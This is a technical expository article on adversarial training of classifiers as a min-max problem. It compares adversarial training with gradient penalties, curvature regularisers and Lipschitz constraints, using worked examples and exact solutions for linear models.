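# Adversarial training as a min-max problem: how it smooths a classifier, compared with gradient penalties and Lipschitz constraints

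## Classifiers, perturbations and the min-max objective

Adversarial training is a way to train a machine-learning classifier so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not change the prediction. Ordinary training lowers the average loss (a number that measures how wrong a prediction is) over a set of examples. Adversarial training replaces the loss at each example with the largest loss that a bounded change to that example can cause, and lowers the average of these worst-case losses. Researchers developed it for image recognition in the mid-2010s, building on much older ideas from statistics and optimisation.

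Adversarial training is usually said to make a classifier smoother. This is roughly right but not very informative, because "smooth" has at least three meanings here. The same is said of gradient penalties, which add a term to the loss for the size of the gradient at the training points, and of Lipschitz constraints, which limit how fast the output can change anywhere. We need some definitions to distinguish the three approaches.

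### Scores, decision regions and losses

A binary classifier assigns each input to one of two classes. An input is a vector x of d numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and its true label y is +1 for class 1 and −1 for the other class. Most classifiers, including neural networks, compute a real number f(x) and predict class 1 when f(x) ≥ 0. Bach (2020), in *Learning theory from first principles*, calls f the score function. The inputs with f(x) ≥ 0 make up the decision region, and its edge is the decision boundary. Different score functions can have the same decision region. For example, f, 10f and f³ make the same predictions. The score is therefore unnecessary for some purposes, and Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, treat a classifier as a set A of inputs, with labels 1 and 0 instead of +1 and −1.

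The margin of an example is y·f(x), the score multiplied by the true label. It is positive when the prediction is right and large when the prediction is also confident.

Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. It is poorly suited to gradient-based training because it is flat except for a jump at the boundary, so its gradient is zero everywhere else. The common substitute is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)) for an example with margin m. It is 2.13 at margin −2, 0.69 at margin 0 and 0.13 at margin 2. (*Logistic regression and surrogate loss functions* (Cesa-Bianchi, 2026) uses base-2 logarithms, which make the value at margin 0 exactly 1 and keep the curve on or above the zero-one loss everywhere. All numbers here use natural logarithms.) The logistic loss never reaches zero, but it flattens out as the margin grows. Its slope has size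 1/(1 + e^m), which is close to 1 for a badly wrong prediction and close to 0 for a confidently right one.

The true distribution of inputs and labels is unknown, so training averages the loss over a sample of n examples. The Bayes classifier has the lowest possible average zero-one loss on the true distribution. It assigns x to class 1 wherever the density of class 1 (the density of inputs with that label, multiplied by the label's frequency) exceeds that of the other class. Where the two densities are equal, the choice of class does not affect the error, and Bungert and colleagues point to that freedom as a potential source of fragility.

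### Adversarial examples

A classifier with a low error rate can still be extremely sensitive to small changes in its input. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and searched for tiny changes that raised the prediction error. The changed images looked the same to a person, but the network misclassified them. They named these images adversarial examples and found one for every sample on every network they studied. Random noise does far less harm. On MNIST handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%; adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 reduced it to 0%. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed this sensitivity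 to linearity. If each of an input's n coordinates moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average magnitude m, a linear score rises by εmn. This increase grows with n even though no coordinate moves by more than ε. Theory for nonlinear networks has mostly dealt with random weights. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) considered random convolutional networks (the standard design for images) with smooth activations and a fixed number of layers. They proved that, for an input x with d coordinates, such a network typically has an adversarial example at Euclidean distance of order ‖x‖/√d, and that one gradient step finds it. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 390, so the change is about 0.25% of the image's Euclidean norm, times a constant that depends on the architecture. The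 result doesn't cover trained networks, but it makes it hard to attribute adversarial examples to training alone.

### Norms and dual norms

The adversary adds a perturbation δ to x, and a norm measures the size of δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among its coordinates, the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm that δ may have, and the points within that distance of x form the ε-ball around x. If x is an image, an ℓ∞ budget allows every pixel to change a little, while an ℓ1 budget limits the total change, which the adversary can concentrate on one pixel.

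The damage a budget permits depends on the dual norm. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) uses the standard definition, in which the dual norm of w is the largest value of w·v over all v with norm at most 1. A budget of ε can therefore change w·x by at most ε times the dual norm of w. If w = (3, −1) and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.25, the adversary can raise the first coordinate of x by 0.25 and lower the second by 0.25, which increases w·x by 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. This equals 0.25 times the ℓ1 norm of w, which is 4. An ℓ2 or ℓ1 budget of the same size would allow a smaller change.

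| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm | Most effective δ for w = (3, −1), ε = 0.25 | Change in w·x |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | (0.25, −0.25) | 1.00 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | (0.24, −0.08) | 0.79 |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | (0.25, 0) | 0.75 |

In two dimensions the gap is modest. With thousands of pixels it is enormous, and a budget means nothing without its norm.

### The min-max objective

Write φ(m) for the loss at margin m. Ordinary training looks for the score function f with the lowest average of φ(y·f(x)). Adversarial training solves

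min over f of E [ sup over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of φ(y·f(x + δ)) ]

where E is the average over the data and "sup", the supremum, is the largest value that the loss attains or approaches within the ball. Some authors leave the surface of the ball out, as Bungert and colleagues do, because this simplifies some technical steps and avoids questions about whether the average of the worst-case loss is well defined.

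The objective nests one optimisation problem inside another. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem: with the classifier fixed, it searches for the perturbation of each example that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the classifier to make the average of those worst losses low. Suppose the score is 3x₁ − x₂ and an example with label +1 sits at (0.5, 0.7). Its margin is 0.8 and its logistic loss is 0.37. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, the inner maximisation moves the example to (0.25, 0.95), where the margin is −0.2 and the loss is 0.80. This flips the prediction, and the outer minimisation uses the loss of 0.80 instead of 0.37.

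Replacing φ with the zero-one loss makes the inner maximum 1 if the classifier mislabels any point in the ball and 0 otherwise. The average of this maximum is one minus the robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs the classifier still labels correctly against an attacker who finds a successful perturbation whenever one exists.

Training on random points from the ball is simpler than searching for the worst one, but it works badly. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that zero-mean noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed direction, so in many cases it hardly makes an input harder to classify. In their MNIST experiment, a network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples after ordinary training, 86.2% after training with each pixel shifted randomly up or down by ε, 90.4% after training with uniform noise, and 17.9% after adversarial training.

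Those authors described their procedure as minimising the worst-case error under an adversary, but they trained on an equal mix of the loss at the clean input and the loss after a single attack step. The following year, Huang and colleagues and Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) each wrote out the min-max problem for neural networks in general. *Understanding Adversarial Training*, the paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, derived it from robust optimisation, the study of solutions that stay good when the data are slightly wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, traced such formulations back to Abraham Wald's work in statistics in the 1930s and 1940s, and their version became the standard one. Mathematicians still start from it. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy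 in Adversarial Training*, state the same problem for a ball in any norm and ask how far its solution can lie from the Bayes classifier.

### How training approximates the maximum

Computing the inner maximum exactly is impractical for a neural network, so researchers usually approximate it with projected gradient ascent. The literature usually calls this PGD, for projected gradient descent on the negative loss. Mądry and colleagues start at a random point in the ℓ∞ ball around x and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. They move every coordinate by a fixed step in the direction of its gradient's sign, move any coordinate that has left the ball back to its surface, and repeat. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, they took 7 steps of size 2 in a ball of radius 8, on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. For MNIST, they took 40 steps of size 0.01 in a ball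 of radius 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1.

This kind of search can underestimate the true maximum but never exceed it, so a stronger attack may uncover more errors. The CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, 50.0% under a 7-step attack like the one used in training, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 93.2% under a single 40-step attack to 89.3% under a 100-step attack with 20 restarts. A robust accuracy figure is therefore incomplete without the attack used to measure it.

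The multi-step search still appears to approximate the maximum reasonably well. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around individual test images and found many distinct local maxima with nearly equal losses. They concede that this does not rule out a rare point with much higher loss that gradients fail to find. But when the perturbation budget was large, networks trained against attacks that take a single large step overfitted to those attacks and had no resistance to the multi-step search.

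The usual method for the outer minimisation also lacks a full theoretical justification. In practice, one finds the perturbed input, holds it fixed, and updates the network as if it were an ordinary training example. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is continuously differentiable. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply, because common networks have kinks and the search returns only approximate maximisers, but they observe that the adversarial loss falls steadily anyway. The theorem also requires the worst point in the ball to be unique. In *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, Bungert and Schmitt (2026) consider this assumption too strong for most real situations and remark that machine-learning practitioners largely ignore the problem. For example, if a linear score gives some coordinate a weight of exactly zero, moving that coordinate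 up or down makes no difference, so the maximiser is not unique, and the worst-case loss has a kink there as a function of the weight.

The mathematical results on what adversarial training does to a classifier mostly concern the exact supremum. Experiments concern the approximation.

### Regularisation and three kinds of smoothness

Regularisation means minimising a loss plus a penalty:

average loss + λ·R(f)

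Here R(f) measures some undesirable property of the classifier and λ > 0 sets its weight. Cesa-Bianchi gives the textbook case, logistic loss plus (λ/2)·‖w‖² for a linear score with weights w. Adversarial training has no explicit penalty, but maximizing the loss over perturbations can produce one. Shaham and colleagues recall an example from regression. Let X be a data matrix and b the targets, and let the adversary add to X any matrix Δ of total (root-sum-of-squares) size at most γ. Then Δw can be any vector of length up to γ‖w‖₂, and the worst one points along the residual Xw − b. The largest possible value of ‖(X + Δ)w − b‖₂ is therefore exactly ‖Xw − b‖₂ + γ‖w‖₂, so protecting against this adversary is the same as penalizing the size of the weights.

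For classifiers, the penalty is harder to identify, and the word "smooth" is ambiguous. Huang and colleagues call a classifier smooth if its predictions do not change significantly under small perturbations of the input. One can make that precise by requiring a small gradient of the loss, a slowly varying score function, or a short or regular decision boundary.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input depends on the margin as well as on the gradient of the score. The score 3x₁ − x₂ has gradient (3, −1) everywhere, with ℓ1 norm 4. The gradient of the logistic loss has ℓ1 norm 2 at an example with margin 0 and only 0.027 at an example with margin 5. So the loss can be almost flat around an example even though the score is as steep there as anywhere else. A gradient penalty on the loss encourages this flatness of the loss, and a first-order expansion of the worst-case loss leads to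 such a penalty.

A slowly varying score function has a small Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input over the whole space. Shaham and colleagues review earlier proposals, including one by Szegedy and colleagues to reduce this constant by penalising the operator norm of each layer's weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The definition of the Lipschitz constant does not involve the data, so a steep slope in an empty region counts as much as one in the middle of a class.

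The steepness of the score does not determine how long or ragged the decision boundary is. In one dimension, the score 1000x has slope 1000 and a single boundary point. The score 0.01·sin(100x) never has a slope above 1, yet it changes sign about 32 times per unit of length, so its decision region consists of thin intervals, and almost every input has an adversarial example within 0.016. A cap on the slope helps only if the margins are also large, and here they never exceed 0.01. For the zero-one loss, which depends only on the decision region, Bungert and colleagues showed that the worst-case objective equals the ordinary error plus ε times a data-weighted perimeter of that region.

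Whichever of these three properties the worst-case term produces, it can produce them only within ε of a data point, because the supremum ranges only over balls around the data. The classifier's behavior farther away doesn't affect the objective, so any smoothness there has to come from something else, such as the limited set of functions that the model can represent.

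## The gradient penalty as a first-order approximation

Over a small enough ball, the loss is almost linear in the input, so the inner maximisation gives a worst-case loss of roughly the ordinary loss plus ε times the size of the input gradient. Researchers therefore often describe adversarial training as a form of gradient penalty. The derivation is short and correct, but it relies on assumptions about the classifier that often fail for deep networks.

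### From the worst case to the gradient

Fix an example and a score function f, and write L(x) = φ(y·f(x)) for the loss as a function of the input alone. The gradient ∇L(x) lists the derivatives of the loss with respect to the coordinates of x, such as pixels. (The gradient that drives ordinary training is a different one, taken with respect to the network's weights.) For a small perturbation δ, the first-order Taylor expansion is

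L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x)·δ

The adversary has no influence on L(x), so only the linear term matters. By the definition of the dual norm, written ‖·‖*, the largest value of ∇L(x)·δ over all δ of norm at most ε is ε‖∇L(x)‖*. Averaging over the data gives

E[ L(x) ] + ε · E[ ‖∇L(x)‖* ]

which is the ordinary objective plus a gradient penalty of weight ε.

*A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2015) carries out this derivation for every ℓp norm and solves for the perturbation that attains the maximum. The solutions are the same as for the earlier linear score w·x, with ∇L(x) in place of w. For an ℓ∞ budget, the solution is the fast gradient sign method, the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues.

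The earlier example has score 3x₁ − x₂, label +1, input (0.5, 0.7) and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25. The margin is 0.8 and the loss is 0.37. The slope of the logistic loss at that margin has size 0.31, so the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient is 0.31 × 4 = 1.24. The first-order estimate of the worst loss is 0.37 + 0.25 × 1.24 = 0.68, and the exact value is 0.80. The estimate is too low because the logistic loss gets steeper as the margin shrinks.

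Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked loss, which halves the weight of the penalty to ε/2. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) points out that for ℓ2 perturbations this mixture reproduces, to first order, the double backpropagation method that Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun proposed in 1991. Drucker and LeCun penalised the Euclidean size of the loss gradient to improve accuracy on new data, without adversaries in mind.

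### The remainder

Taylor's theorem also limits the error. Suppose L is twice differentiable, and let C be the largest absolute second derivative of L along any direction of norm 1, anywhere in the ball. Then L(x + δ) differs from its linear approximation by at most ½Cε² for every allowed δ, so the two maxima differ by no more than that:

| max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) − L(x) − ε‖∇L(x)‖* | ≤ ½Cε²

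In the example, the second derivative of the logistic loss never exceeds ¼, and a step of ℓ∞ norm 1 changes the score by at most 4, so C is at most ¼ × 4² = 4. The bound on the error is ½ × 4 × 0.25² = 0.125, and the actual error is 0.117. With a budget of 0.025, a tenth of the original, the actual error drops to 0.0011, about a hundredth of what it was.

C depends on the norm, and the difference is large for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 coordinates. A perturbation that moves each of them by ε has a Euclidean length of about 55ε, so C for ℓ∞ perturbations can be up to 3,072 times the largest second derivative along a direction of Euclidean length 1. For the common budget of 8/255, ε² is only about 0.001, but multiplying it by 3,072 gives about 3.

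García Trillos and García Trillos (2021), in *On the Regularized Risk of Distributionally Robust Learning over Deep Neural Networks*, turned this argument into a theorem about training. Their adversary shifts the data distribution as a whole, which includes as a special case the adversary that moves every input by at most ε. In that case the theorem says that, for every setting θ of the network's parameters,

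worst-case objective(θ) = E[ L(x) ] + ε · E[ ‖∇L(x)‖* ] + O(ε²)

where O(ε²) stands for an error of at most a constant times ε², and the same constant works for all θ. It follows that the lowest achievable values of the two objectives also differ by O(ε²), and that a minimiser of either one comes within O(ε²) of the minimum of the other. The theorem assumes that the data lie in a bounded region and that the loss is twice differentiable in the input, with second derivatives below a single bound that holds for every θ.

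The theorem compares values of the objective, and two classifiers with nearly the same value can have different decision boundaries, so it does not guarantee that the two methods find similar classifiers. The uniform bound on curvature is also a strong assumption. Even a linear score with weights w violates it when the weights are unrestricted, because the curvature of its logistic loss can be as large as ¼‖w‖*². The gradient penalty itself does not prevent training from choosing parameters θ that give the loss very large curvature.

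### Random noise has a weaker effect

The linear term remains only because the adversary chooses the direction of the perturbation. With zero-mean noise it averages to zero, as Goodfellow and colleagues observed, so the leading term is quadratic. If the noise is independent with variance σ² in each coordinate, the average loss rises by about σ²/2 times the trace of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of L).

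If each coordinate in the running example moves up or down by 0.25 with equal probability, the loss rises by 0.066 on average and by 0.43 in the worst case. With changes of 0.025, the average rise is 0.0007 and the worst-case rise is 0.032. Making the changes ten times smaller therefore reduces the effect of random noise about a hundredfold, but the effect of the adversary only about thirteenfold.

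The second derivatives in this noise term can be negative, so the term has no lower bound and is unsafe to minimise directly. In *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, Bishop (1995) showed that training can instead use a non-negative term that contains only first derivatives of the network's output. Noise therefore also produces a kind of gradient penalty, but one of order ε², which fits the poor results that Goodfellow and colleagues had with noise on MNIST.

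### Which gradient, and to which power

Several different terms are called "gradient penalties", but the derivation above gives only one of them, the norm of the loss gradient. For the logistic model, this equals the norm of the score gradient multiplied by 1 − p, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) is the probability that the model assigns to the true class at margin m. The penalty is therefore small on examples that the classifier already gets right with confidence, as in the earlier example with 3x₁ − x₂.

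Guo, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *On Connections between Regularizations for Improving DNN Robustness*, worked out this dependence for binary networks with ReLU activations, the standard activation max(0, z), which makes the score piecewise linear. Let ν be the Euclidean norm of the score gradient at x. Their formulas give the following penalties, in units of ν²:

| Probability of the true class | Squared loss gradient | Curvature of the loss | Squared score gradient |
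|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 1 |

Researchers disagree about whether it is a defect that the penalty fades once the classifier fits an example. Lyu and colleagues consider it an advantage, because the method does not over-regularise examples that need no help. Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019), in *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, wanted to avoid it, so they penalised the ℓ1 norm of the gradient of each of the network's outputs, which keeps the penalty active after the classifier has fitted the example. The fading correctly reflects how little an adversary can raise the loss as long as the ball is small enough for the margin to stay large throughout. When the decision boundary runs through the ball, the loss gradient at the centre can be tiny even though the example is vulnerable.

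Shrinking the score gradient does not necessarily make a classifier more robust either. Multiplying f by 0.1 cuts its gradient to a tenth without changing any prediction or adversarial example. Finlay and Oberman (2019) likewise point out, in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, that a smaller loss gradient does not help if the gap between the current loss and the loss at which the prediction flips shrinks by the same factor.

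Many implementations square the gradient norm. Finlay and Oberman derive the squared penalty from an adversary with no fixed budget, which chooses a perturbation δ to maximize the increase in loss minus ‖δ‖²/(2τ), where τ > 0 is a constant and a larger τ penalizes perturbations less. (They write δ for the constant τ.) For a linear loss, the maximum is (τ/2)‖∇L(x)‖*². If the curvature is at most C and τ is below 1/C, the maximum is at most this amount divided by 1 − τC. Squaring the norm makes the penalty push hardest on the few steepest examples. Two examples with gradient norms 0 and 2 have the same total penalty as two examples with norms 1 and 1 under the plain norm, but twice the total under the squared norm.

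### Computing the penalty

The penalty contains a derivative with respect to the input, and training must differentiate it again with respect to the weights. Double backpropagation does this directly, using one pass of automatic differentiation to compute ∇L(x) and a second pass, back through the first, to differentiate the norm of ∇L(x) with respect to the weights.

Finlay and Oberman found this too expensive for large networks and replaced it with a finite difference. They compute the gradient once, scale it to a direction d of length 1, hold d fixed, and estimate the norm as

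‖∇L(x)‖ ≈ ( L(x + hd) − L(x) ) / h

with a small step h, 0.01 in their experiments. This needs only two ordinary backward passes. On networks of the size used for MNIST it was about 10% faster than double backpropagation, and on CIFAR-10 networks about 50% faster. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, had already used the same estimate with h = 0.001.

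The step size h affects the training method as well as the numerical accuracy. When h = ε, adding ε times the finite difference to L(x) gives exactly L(x + εd), the loss after a single attack step. Increasing h from near zero to ε therefore moves from the gradient penalty to single-step adversarial training. Finlay and Oberman consider the finite-difference error useful because minimising the estimate also discourages the loss from bending upwards within distance h of the data.

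### The slope at a point and the rise across a ball

Two one-dimensional examples show how far apart the penalty and the worst-case term can be.

The first-order approximation can badly underestimate the worst loss when the loss is nearly flat at the training example but steep nearby. Let the score be f(x) = 40(x − 0.3), and put an example with label −1 at x = 0. Its margin is 12, and its loss is ln(1 + exp(40(x − 0.3))). At x = 0 the loss is 0.000006 and its slope is 0.00025. With ε = 0.5, the first-order estimate of the worst loss is about 0.00013, but the true worst loss, at x = 0.5, is about 8.0. The gradient penalty at this example is practically zero, even though the decision boundary at x = 0.3 lies inside the ball and the adversary can flip the prediction.

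The first-order estimate is reasonable for small ε but gets much worse as ε grows. Below the boundary, this loss grows by a factor of e for every 0.025 that x moves to the right. The true rise exceeds the estimate by 23% at ε = 0.01, and is 13 times the estimate at ε = 0.1 and about 65,000 times at ε = 0.5. The bound from the previous pages still holds, but it is too loose to be useful. The curvature reaches 400 at the boundary, so at ε = 0.5 the bound is ½ × 400 × 0.5² = 50.

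In the second example, the penalty errs in the opposite direction. Let the loss near x = 0 be c + 0.01·sin(1000x), a constant plus fine ripples. Its slope at 0 is 10, so with ε = 0.1 the gradient penalty is 1. But the loss can rise by at most 0.01, because the sine never exceeds 1. The penalty overstates the possible increase by a factor of 100, and training will sacrifice accuracy elsewhere to remove ripples that barely help an adversary.

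| Example | First-order estimate of the rise | True largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden steepness, ε = 0.5 | 0.00012 | 8.0 |
| Harmless ripples, ε = 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Both errors have the same origin. The change in loss from x to x + δ is the sum of the slopes along the whole path between them:

L(x + δ) − L(x) = ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∇L(x + tδ)·δ dt

The gradient penalty replaces every slope on the path with the slope at x, where the path starts. In the first example, the loss is flat at x and steep later on, and in the second, the slopes further along cancel the one at x. Adversarial training penalizes the rise in loss across the ball, regardless of how steep the loss is at x.

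Seck and colleagues reached a similar view from their experiments, reporting that penalising gradients at the training points alone is ineffective against adversarial examples. They got better results by also penalising the gradient at an adversarial point near each training point. They argue that if the gradient is close to zero at both points, and the points are close together, the output hardly changes between them. This doesn't follow, because the output can have zero slope at both points and still change steeply between them. Their own inequality uses the largest gradient anywhere on the segment. Penalising the gradient at a second point makes it less likely that a steep region goes unpenalised, but does not rule it out.

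### The premises in a neural network

The argument that adversarial training and the gradient penalty are equivalent is valid if the perturbation budget is small, the loss is differentiable and its curvature is bounded. Each of these assumptions is doubtful for deep networks, for a different reason.

A budget is small if the quadratic term is negligible compared with the linear one, which the bound guarantees when ε is far below 2‖∇L(x)‖*/C. An effective gradient penalty reduces ‖∇L(x)‖* during training, so the range of budgets for which the approximation is known to hold shrinks unless curvature falls too. In practice, the approximation does seem to work for very small budgets. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range and found that gradient penalties and adversarial training gave almost the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability.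 The common benchmark budget of 8/255 is about six times as large, which makes the bound on the remainder about forty times as large.

The size of the curvature depends heavily on how the network was trained. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure the remainder directly. They define γ(ε, x) as the largest gap, over the ball, between the loss and its linear approximation. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, γ at the training points was of order 10 when they trained with one or two attack steps, and of order 0.1 when they used four or more. For comparison, a network that assigns equal probability to all ten classes has a loss of 2.3.

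*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) also supports this. The single-step attack maximizes the linear term exactly, so extra steps would gain nothing if the loss were linear. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 4/255, accuracy was 38.0% under the single-step attack and 0.2% under a 20-step attack. After fine-tuning on adversarial examples, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%.

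The first-order approximation describes a network well after strong adversarial training has made its loss nearly linear around the data. It describes ordinary networks badly, so the equivalence is least reliable when a gradient penalty is used as a shortcut around that training. Training against the first-order adversary alone can make the approximation worse, because a network can resist a single-step attack by making its loss surface curve sharply.

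A ReLU network's score is not differentiable everywhere. It is exactly linear on each region of input space where the same units are active, and its gradient jumps at the border between two regions. In *Adversarial Training without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) show that when an input crosses a border at which one unit switches off, the matrix by which the network multiplies the input changes by a rank-one term, so the network's response changes along a single direction in input space. One of their methods, which penalises the network's response within the current region, kept up with 40-step adversarial training on MNIST for perturbations of up to 1.2% of the image's Euclidean norm, but fell behind for larger ones.

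Local derivatives can be misleading. Suppose the score is −5 + 40·max(0, x − 0.1), again with an example of label −1 at x = 0. The first and second derivatives of both the score and the loss are zero there, so a penalty computed from derivatives at that point cannot reflect the increase in loss nearby. With ε = 0.5, the loss rises from 0.007 to 11. When an input lies close to a kink like the one at x = 0.1, the error of the linear approximation is proportional to ε instead of ε², the same order as the penalty. García Trillos and García Trillos assume two derivatives, which excludes ReLU networks.

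Smooth activations remove the kinks, but the first-order estimate can still be far off. Qin and colleagues replace ReLU with softplus, ln(1 + e^z), because their method needs a smooth loss. The hidden-steepness loss above is a softplus of 40(x − 0.3), so it has derivatives of every order, yet its first-order estimate is wrong by a factor of tens of thousands.

### Penalties on curvature and on nonlinearity

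A natural reply is to keep the gradient penalty's general approach and also penalise whatever the linear approximation leaves out. Finlay and Oberman give a condition that shows what this would achieve. Let ω(ε) be the largest amount by which the loss exceeds its linear approximation within distance ε of any input, and let L₀ be the loss below which the prediction is certainly right. Then no perturbation smaller than ε can cause an error at x if

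L₀ − L(x) − ω(ε) ≥ ε‖∇L(x)‖*

A low loss and a small gradient are thus enough if ω(ε) is also small. This condition does not require second derivatives, so it also applies to ReLU networks.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed CURE to reduce the curvature of the loss. They approximate the loss by a quadratic to analyze how far an input must move before the prediction flips. Suppose the loss must rise by 1 for this to happen, its gradient has norm 1, and the direction of greatest curvature coincides with the gradient. The input must then move a distance of 1 if the curvature is zero, but only 0.5 if the curvature is 4, since 0.5 + ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 1.

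To penalise all curvature they would need the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the Hessian, which is far too expensive to compute for an image. This sum equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian directions z, where H is the Hessian, and the product Hz is approximately the change in the gradient over a small step h along z, divided by h. They then drop the averaging and use a single direction, the normalised sign of the gradient. The penalty is

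‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose this direction because curvature concentrates there. On CIFAR-10, the cosine between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature averaged 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. They deliberately avoided a tiny step h because a ReLU network's score has zero curvature at almost every point, so only comparing gradients some distance apart can detect the kinks between them. Networks trained this way were somewhat less robust than adversarially trained ones, which they attribute either to effects beyond second order or to imperfect tuning.

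García Trillos and García Trillos derive related penalties from the min-max problem. CURE penalizes curvature of either sign, while their version for small gradients penalizes only positive curvature. This difference seems right, because negative curvature makes the loss rise more slowly than it would at a constant slope, which doesn't help an adversary.

Qin and colleagues penalise nonlinearity directly. From the definition of γ, for every δ in the ball,

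|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |∇L(x)·δ| + γ(ε, x)

Their method, the local linearity regulariser, searches the ball for the perturbation δ at which the linear approximation is most wrong. It then adds to the loss a multiple of γ and a multiple of |∇L(x)·δ| at that perturbation. They argue that, under certain approximations, a small γ forces the gradient term to be small, so γ alone would suffice. However, keeping both terms worked better on ImageNet, a large photo dataset.

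In the two one-dimensional examples, these methods can detect the hidden steepness, but neither helps with the harmless ripples. For the hidden steepness, γ is 8.0, so the local linearity regulariser penalises the full rise. CURE's penalty depends on the step h. It is 0.0002 at h = 0.1 and about 1,600 at h = 0.5, so h has to be large enough to reach the steep part. For the ripples, the loss can rise by only 0.01, but it departs from its tangent line by about 1 at the edge of the ball, so γ adds about 1 to the existing gradient penalty. The gradient term and γ together give an upper bound on the rise, so making both small guarantees a small rise, but the rise can be small even when neither term is.

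The local linearity regulariser also loses part of the gradient penalty's appeal, because finding the worst violation of linearity requires another maximisation over the ball. Qin and colleagues do this by taking gradient steps on the input, as in adversarial training, but they need far fewer steps.

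## Linear models, where the worst case can be solved exactly

With a linear score, the inner maximisation has an exact solution for every perturbation budget, so it needs neither a numerical search nor a Taylor approximation. The solution shows that adversarial training penalises the size of the weights, as many older methods do, but applies the penalty inside the loss. This affects which examples the penalty acts on and sometimes whether it limits the weights.

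### The margin shift

Let the score be f(x) = w·x + b. Moving an example by δ changes its margin by y·(w·δ). By the definition of the dual norm, the adversary can lower the margin by ε‖w‖* and no more. The usual classification losses never increase as the margin grows, so the lowest margin gives the highest loss:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of φ(y·f(x + δ)) = φ(y·f(x) − ε‖w‖*)

Adversarial training of a linear classifier is therefore ordinary training with ε‖w‖* subtracted from every margin. The shift is the same for every example because a linear score has the same slope everywhere. The shift flips a correct prediction when the margin is below ε‖w‖*, meaning the example lies within ε of the decision boundary.

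Goodfellow and colleagues derived this for the logistic loss and ℓ∞ perturbations, though their printed formula multiplies the shift by the label, which is right only for y = +1. Their logistic regression for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% under this exact attack with a budget of 0.25. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves a version for any convex loss, including regression losses that rise on both sides of a target. The worst perturbation then moves the score either up or down by ε‖w‖*, and the worst-case loss is the larger of the two resulting losses.

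### Inside and outside the loss

The table uses the logistic loss and the running example, where w = (3, −1) and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.25, so ε‖w‖* = 1. It compares how much three penalties add to the loss of a single example: the worst-case term, the loss-gradient penalty with weight ε, and a plain weight penalty ε‖w‖* added outside the loss.

| Margin | Ordinary loss | Worst-case term | Loss-gradient penalty | Outside weight penalty |
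|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.186 | 0.119 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 1 |
| −4 | 4.018 | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1 |

The worst-case term and the gradient penalty are almost zero at margin 6, because the logistic loss is nearly flat there. The outside penalty does not depend on the example, so it still adds 1.

Because the logistic loss is convex, it gets steeper as the margin falls, so the worst-case term is always larger than the gradient penalty. The slope never reaches 1, which keeps the worst-case term below the outside penalty:

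ε‖w‖*·|φ′(m)| ≤ φ(m − ε‖w‖*) − φ(m) ≤ ε‖w‖*

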